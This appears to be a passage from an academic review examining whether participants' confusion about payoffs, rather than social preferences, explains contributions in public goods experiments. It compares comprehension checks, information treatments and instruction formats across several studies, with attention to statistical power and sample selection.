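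Evidence from the box doesn't resolve the objection about the task, because the box removes the payoff rules as well as the social reasons to give. We can't infer from the uncertainty of people who have never seen the rules whether people who have read them give to computers by mistake, out of habit or to avoid feeling greedy.

An experimenter could try a game with full rules and no partners. Participants would learn that a token they keep is worth one unit, that a token they put in a fund returns 0.4, and that they will receive a further amount that does not depend on their choice. This description would make the loss from contributing easy to see, and people would probably make fewer mistakes than in the ordinary game. It may not be possible to remove the social meaning of a public goods game without making it easier to understand.

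Camerer's wider evidence doesn't settle the matter either. Even if people in many cultures help others deliberately, and brain research supports this, much of the giving in one unfamiliar laboratory game could still come from error. Measuring how much requires evidence from the game itself. Burton-Chellew and Guérin tried to provide it by keeping human partners and the standard rules in the main game and changing only the feedback between rounds. This largely avoids the objection when studying why giving declines, but it can't explain why people give so much in the first round, because they choose that amount before they receive any feedback.

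## Testing directly whether participants understand the game

When a participant gives money to a computer, researchers have to infer the reason. Goeschl and Lohse (2018), in *Cooperation in public good games. Calculated or confused?*, used these gifts to measure confusion, and nearly half of their participants gave something. This measure would count someone who knowingly gives a computer one token out of habit as confused, and would miss someone who misreads the payoffs but happens to keep everything.

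Researchers can test understanding more directly with a comprehension check, asking participants which choice earns them the most. They can also tell participants the answer and see whether they give less. Both methods can be used with human partners and the ordinary rules, so critics can't object that participants were playing a different game. The results so far conflict, partly because researchers disagree about what participants have to know to count as understanding the game.

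### What participants have to know

Goeschl and Lohse cite a definition under which participants understand a game if they know which choices are available, what each player knows when choosing, how the choices determine the outcome, and how the outcome determines everyone's payoff.

Ordinary control questions can miss some of this. They typically state what everyone gives and ask the participant to calculate the earnings. In the standard game with 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4, each of four members earns 32 tokens if they all give everything and 20 if they all keep everything. A participant could calculate both numbers correctly and still conclude that giving raises their own earnings. To see that it doesn't, they have to compare their own options while holding the others' contributions fixed. If the other three give 30 tokens in total, the participant earns 32 by keeping everything and 20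 by giving everything.

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) found that standard control questions did not guarantee that participants understood the game. They asked participants whether the amount a player should give to earn as much as possible in one round would "depend on what the other people in their group contribute". The correct answer is no, because giving nothing always earns the most.

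Participants who misunderstood the game gave more than those who understood it. Katuščák and Miklánek note that conditional cooperators were also more likely than free riders to misunderstand it. We would expect this if people match what others give because they think it earns them more money.

But the correlation has other possible explanations. People who have just matched the others out of fairness may answer by describing what they did. The question is also easy to misread, because a player's earnings depend heavily on what the others give, even though the best contribution does not. The words "any one particular round" may also remind people of later rounds, in which their giving could influence the others.

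Burton-Chellew and Guérin dealt with this last problem by asking about a game "played for one round only". They offered four answers: no, yes, sometimes and do not know. The new wording still doesn't help people who confuse the best contribution with the earnings it produces. Someone guessing at random would also be wrong three times out of four, so we can't tell from a high failure rate what people mistakenly believe.

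### A compulsory quiz and a new question

In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to remove as much confusion as possible before measuring what was left. In two experiments, participants received feedback on ten control questions and had to answer them correctly before continuing. The researchers then asked them how much they should contribute to the project to maximize their own benefit, supposing the rest of the group had given 30 units. Only 2.5 percent of participants in the first experiment and 4 percent in the second misunderstood.

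These trained participants gave significantly more to people than to computers. The mix of conditional cooperators, free riders and other types also differed significantly between the two kinds of partner, whereas the 2016 study had found much the same mix with both. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences, not confusion, are the crucial factor when people play with other people.

But participants also gave a good deal to the computers, and gave more when the computers gave more. Wang and colleagues suggest that social norms may be the main reason. Shandong University's *Professor Li Jianbiao's Research Group Makes New Progress in Resolving Cooperative Confusion* (2025) describes the new question as a way to separate what participants understand from what they do.

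Strømland and colleagues replied that the participants had not understood the game as well as Wang and colleagues thought. In the second experiment, 74 percent gave a wrong answer to the 2016 question, although all of them had passed the quiz. Wang and colleagues had reported this figure but thought the 2016 question was not directly relevant to misunderstanding the game. Strømland and colleagues answered that anyone who understands the game should get both questions right.

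| | Question by Wang and colleagues | 2016 question |
|---|---|---|
| What it asks for | The best contribution when the others give 30 units | Whether the best contribution depends on what the others give |
| Correct answer | Nothing | No |
| Wrong answers in the second experiment | 4% | 74% |
| Would someone who thinks that matching pays best get it wrong? | Yes | Yes |
| Would someone who thinks their giving changes the others' giving in the same round get it wrong? | Probably not | Yes |

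Strømland and colleagues emphasize the belief in the last row. Some participants may understand that the game has one round but imagine that they choose first and the others respond. Wang and colleagues' question fixes the others' contributions in advance, so these participants can answer it correctly despite this belief.

The newer check does have this gap, but the gap doesn't explain why people match computers in a contribution table, because the table also fixes what the others give. The mistake that would explain it is believing that matching pays best, and almost everyone avoided that mistake when Wang and colleagues asked about a specific case. So the 74 percent figure is good evidence that many participants did not fully understand the game, but it does not show that they matched others in order to earn more.

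On the other hand, the quiz may have taught people that the answer is zero without teaching them why. They could then repeat the answer to a similar question but fail to apply it when the question was worded differently or when they had to choose how much to give.

If confusion causes matching, the people who failed the 2016 question should have behaved differently from those who passed it. Wang and colleagues found no significant relationship between participants' answers and their behavioural types. Strømland and colleagues object that the sample of 72 was far too small to find one. About 53 participants answered incorrectly and 19 correctly. With groups of that size, the share of conditional cooperators would have to differ by roughly 37 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

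### Do trained participants follow a norm?

The second reply, *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (2024), by Fosgaard and Wengström, mainly criticizes the lack of a baseline. Wang and colleagues attributed the low rate of confusion to their ten questions with feedback, but to show this they would have needed another group of participants with fewer questions and less feedback. Fosgaard and Wengström also thought the substantial giving to computers contradicted the claim that confusion was unimportant.

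It would not be a contradiction if Wang and colleagues are right about norms, but two results from Ferraro and Vossler's research make norms a less convincing explanation for most giving to computers. Fosgaard and Wengström mention that participants gave less to computers when the instructions called contributions donations instead of investments. The word "donation" should bring a norm of generosity to mind, so people following such a norm might be expected to give more. A confused person, however, could easily take "investment" to mean something that makes a profit. The drop therefore fits confusion better, although some people may have found it absurd to donate to a computer.

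Goeschl and Lohse report that when Ferraro and Vossler gave participants a table of payoffs, the share who gave anything to computers fell from 60 to 15 percent. The table makes the cost of contributing much easier to see without changing whether one ought to contribute. In group interviews afterwards, most participants said they had trouble finding the best strategy, or had split their money because they were unsure what was best. None mentioned returning money to the experimenter as a main motive.

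Neither result rules out norms as a reason for giving among the people Wang and colleagues trained. Training may have removed most of the mistakes that the payoff table removed in the earlier experiment, leaving norms to explain a larger share of the remaining giving. But then the conclusion applies only to trained participants, and can't establish that people in earlier experiments, who had less training, understood what they were doing.

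In *Reply to Strømland et al.* (2024), Wang and colleagues argued that experimenters should minimize confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. They again rejected confusion as an explanation in *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström* (2024). Minimizing confusion is sensible advice for new experiments measuring social preferences, but it doesn't help much with the many existing results from participants who may have been confused. Researchers also still need a good measure of confusion to know whether they have minimized it.

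### Why the error rates differ so much

Strømland and colleagues also point to a much larger experiment, published by Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström in 2017. It had 2,042 participants and included a question similar to the newer one by Wang and colleagues. About 40 percent got it wrong, although they too had passed several quiz questions before playing. Confused participants also fell into noticeably different behavioural types from the others.

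The difference between 4 and 40 percent is too large to be due to chance. Four percent of 72 is only three people, but the true rate in the second experiment by Wang and colleagues was probably still below 12 percent. Better training or a different kind of participant could account for the difference, but researchers can't tell which without a baseline group.

Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström tested understanding with six items and paid participants for doing well. The items covered which choice earns the participant the most and which is best for the group. Many participants were confused about each. The amount of confusion also changed when the researchers described the same game as taking money from the fund instead of giving money to it.

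Mistakes about how giving affects the group can hide generosity. Someone who doesn't realize that giving raises the group's total earnings may keep everything and look selfish, even though they would have given if they had known it would help. This person could still pass a comprehension check that covers only the participant's own earnings.

Asking people whether they understood is much less informative, because people who have misread a game usually don't know it, and most of them will say that they understood. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* found the same results after leaving out the 2.8 percent of participants who reported that they had not fully understood the task, but others may have misread it without knowing.

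### Telling participants which choice pays

Researchers in Munich took the simplest approach and told some participants how the game's incentives work. They had 93 undergraduates play in groups of three, with 20 points each and a marginal per capita return (MPCR) of 0.5. All of them read the standard instructions, and 45 also read a paragraph explaining that giving nothing maximizes a participant's own income whatever the others do, and that the group earns the most if everyone gives everything. The paragraph also warned that people who give more than the rest of their group earn less than the others.

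All participants then answered 16 control questions, chose a single contribution, filled in a contribution table and played ten rounds in fixed groups. These were the results:

| | Told which choice pays | Standard instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Control questions answered correctly | 81% | 75% |
| Conditional cooperators | 66.7% | 60.4% |
| Free riders | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| Single contribution, out of 20 | 8.02 | 9.23 |
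| Average contribution over ten rounds | 7.47 | 9.14 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that confusion is unlikely to explain the usual patterns of cooperation. The most persuasive evidence comes from the group that had just been shown a paragraph saying that giving nothing would earn them the most. They still gave 40 percent of their points, and two thirds of them still matched the others in the table. If they read and believed the paragraph, they must have had some other reason to give.

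The comparison between the groups is much weaker evidence about how much confusion adds to giving. The researchers calculated that the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the paragraph lowered the single contribution by at least 3.81 points, from 9.23 to 5.42, which is 41 percent of all giving under the standard instructions. If confusion had accounted for a quarter of giving and the paragraph had removed all of it, the experiment would more likely than not have missed the effect. The observed drop was 1.21 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the standard deviations, from a drop of 3.9 points to a rise of 1.5.

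The result for conditional cooperation is somewhat more informative. The share of conditional cooperators was 6 percentage points higher among people who had read the paragraph, with a confidence interval from about 13 points lower to 26 points higher. This makes it unlikely that most conditional cooperators match others only because nobody has told them which choice earns them the most money.

It is also unclear how much the paragraph improved understanding, because participants who read it did not answer significantly more control questions correctly. They may have remembered the advice without being able to calculate payoffs, which would make the control questions a poor test of what they had learned. Or many may have skimmed the paragraph, in which case it couldn't have removed much confusion. Paying some participants for correct answers to the control questions did not significantly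 change their answers or how much they gave.

The paragraph may also have affected giving in other ways. It told participants that the group would do best if everyone cooperated, which could encourage generous people to give more. The warning about earning less than the others could lead people to give less. A small overall change might therefore be the net result of larger, opposing effects.

The payoff table in Ferraro and Vossler's experiment had a much larger effect on giving to computers than the paragraph in the Munich experiment had on giving to people. We would expect this if giving to computers is mostly a mistake and giving to people often is not. But participants may also learn more from a table that shows the cost of each choice than from a paragraph, and the two experiments used different participants and games.

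### When longer instructions make things worse

Giving participants more to read does not always help. In *Is intuition really cooperative?*, Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018) tested three versions of the instructions online with 935 people in the United Kingdom. Participants played one round in groups of four, with 40 pence each and an MPCR of 0.5. After choosing, they answered two questions, which contribution would earn them the most and which would earn the group the most. Each correct answer paid 20 pence, and Isler and colleagues counted people as having understood only if they got both right.

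| Instructions | Participants who understood |
|---|---|
| Short, 202 words | 43.3% |
| Long, 730 words with formulas and worked calculations | 31.8% |
| Short text with an on-screen calculator | 51.4% |

The long version, which Isler and colleagues modelled on the instructions economists commonly use in laboratories, lowered understanding by 11.5 percentage points compared with the short one. Online participants may have skimmed the formulas, whereas people in a laboratory have fewer distractions and can ask for help. The calculator let participants enter different contributions and see what everyone would earn, so they could find the answer without arithmetic, but almost half still failed.

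With all three versions, people who understood the game gave about as much as people who did not. This seems to contradict the 2016 finding that misunderstanding goes with more giving. One possible reason is that Isler and colleagues combined two kinds of mistake. People who wrongly think that giving earns them more probably give too much, while people who don't realize that giving helps the group may give too little. If both kinds are common, the average contribution of everyone who failed could be close to that of the people who passed.

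The two groups could also have given the same amount on average for different reasons. Participants gave more than half of their money on average, even when Isler and colleagues made them think for at least ten seconds. Unsure people could produce such an average by choosing amounts near the middle, and people who understood could produce it if some gave everything and others nothing. But those who understood gave no less, so misunderstanding can't have been the only reason for giving in this experiment.

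Some evidence suggests that these tests separate people who think about the game in different ways. With the short instructions, Isler and colleagues found that participants gave more when they had to decide within ten seconds, but the effect was clear only among those who understood the game. Goeschl and Lohse found that time pressure lowered giving, again only among people they did not class as confused. The effects went in opposite directions, possibly because the experiments were designed differently. In Isler and colleagues' experiment, the difference in the effect between participants who understood the game and those who did not could also have been due to chance, because the estimates were imprecise.

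### How a quiz changes the people who take it

A comprehension quiz can change how participants play, because those who get feedback and must keep trying until they are right learn the game from it. This helps researchers study what people do once they understand, but behaviour after the quiz no longer shows how confused they were before. Some participants may also pass by trying one number after another, so passing a compulsory quiz is weaker evidence of understanding than answering correctly the first time.

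Other experimenters exclude people who fail the comprehension test. If Isler and colleagues had done this, they would have lost 57 percent of the participants who read the short instructions. Those who remain may be better at arithmetic or more patient than those excluded, and they may also be more or less generous.

Suppose 60 of 100 participants understand the game and give 30 percent of their money, while the other 40 do not understand it and give 50 percent. The average is 38 percent. Excluding the 40 lowers it to 30 percent, which suggests that confusion added 8 percentage points. But if the researcher taught those 40 people the game instead, they might be more or less generous than the others. If they gave 20 percent, the overall average would be 26 percent, so confusion would have added 12 points. If they gave 40 percent, the average would be 34 percent, and confusion would have added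 only 4 points.

A quiz can also influence how people play. Someone who has just answered questions about maximizing their own income may assume that this is the purpose of the game and give less to people and computers alike. Worked examples in which everyone contributes could have the opposite effect. Experimenters can avoid this by asking questions after the game, as Isler and colleagues did. But by then, participants may have worked out something they didn't know when they chose, or may give answers that make their choices look sensible.

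Experimenters could separate these effects by randomly assigning people to ordinary or extended training and, within each group, to human or computer partners. This design would provide the baseline that Fosgaard and Wengström asked for. The Munich researchers proposed a related experiment that would vary what participants learn about the computer's program. They predicted that people would keep more of their money if the best response to the program were clearer.

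If training mainly corrects mistakes, giving to computers should fall sharply, as it did with Ferraro and Vossler's payoff table, and much of what trained people still give to humans would have to come from other motives. If training mainly makes people think about money, giving to humans should fall too, even among those who already understood the game. If people still give to computers after they can explain in their own words why it costs them money, Wang and colleagues' explanation based on norms would be much more convincing.
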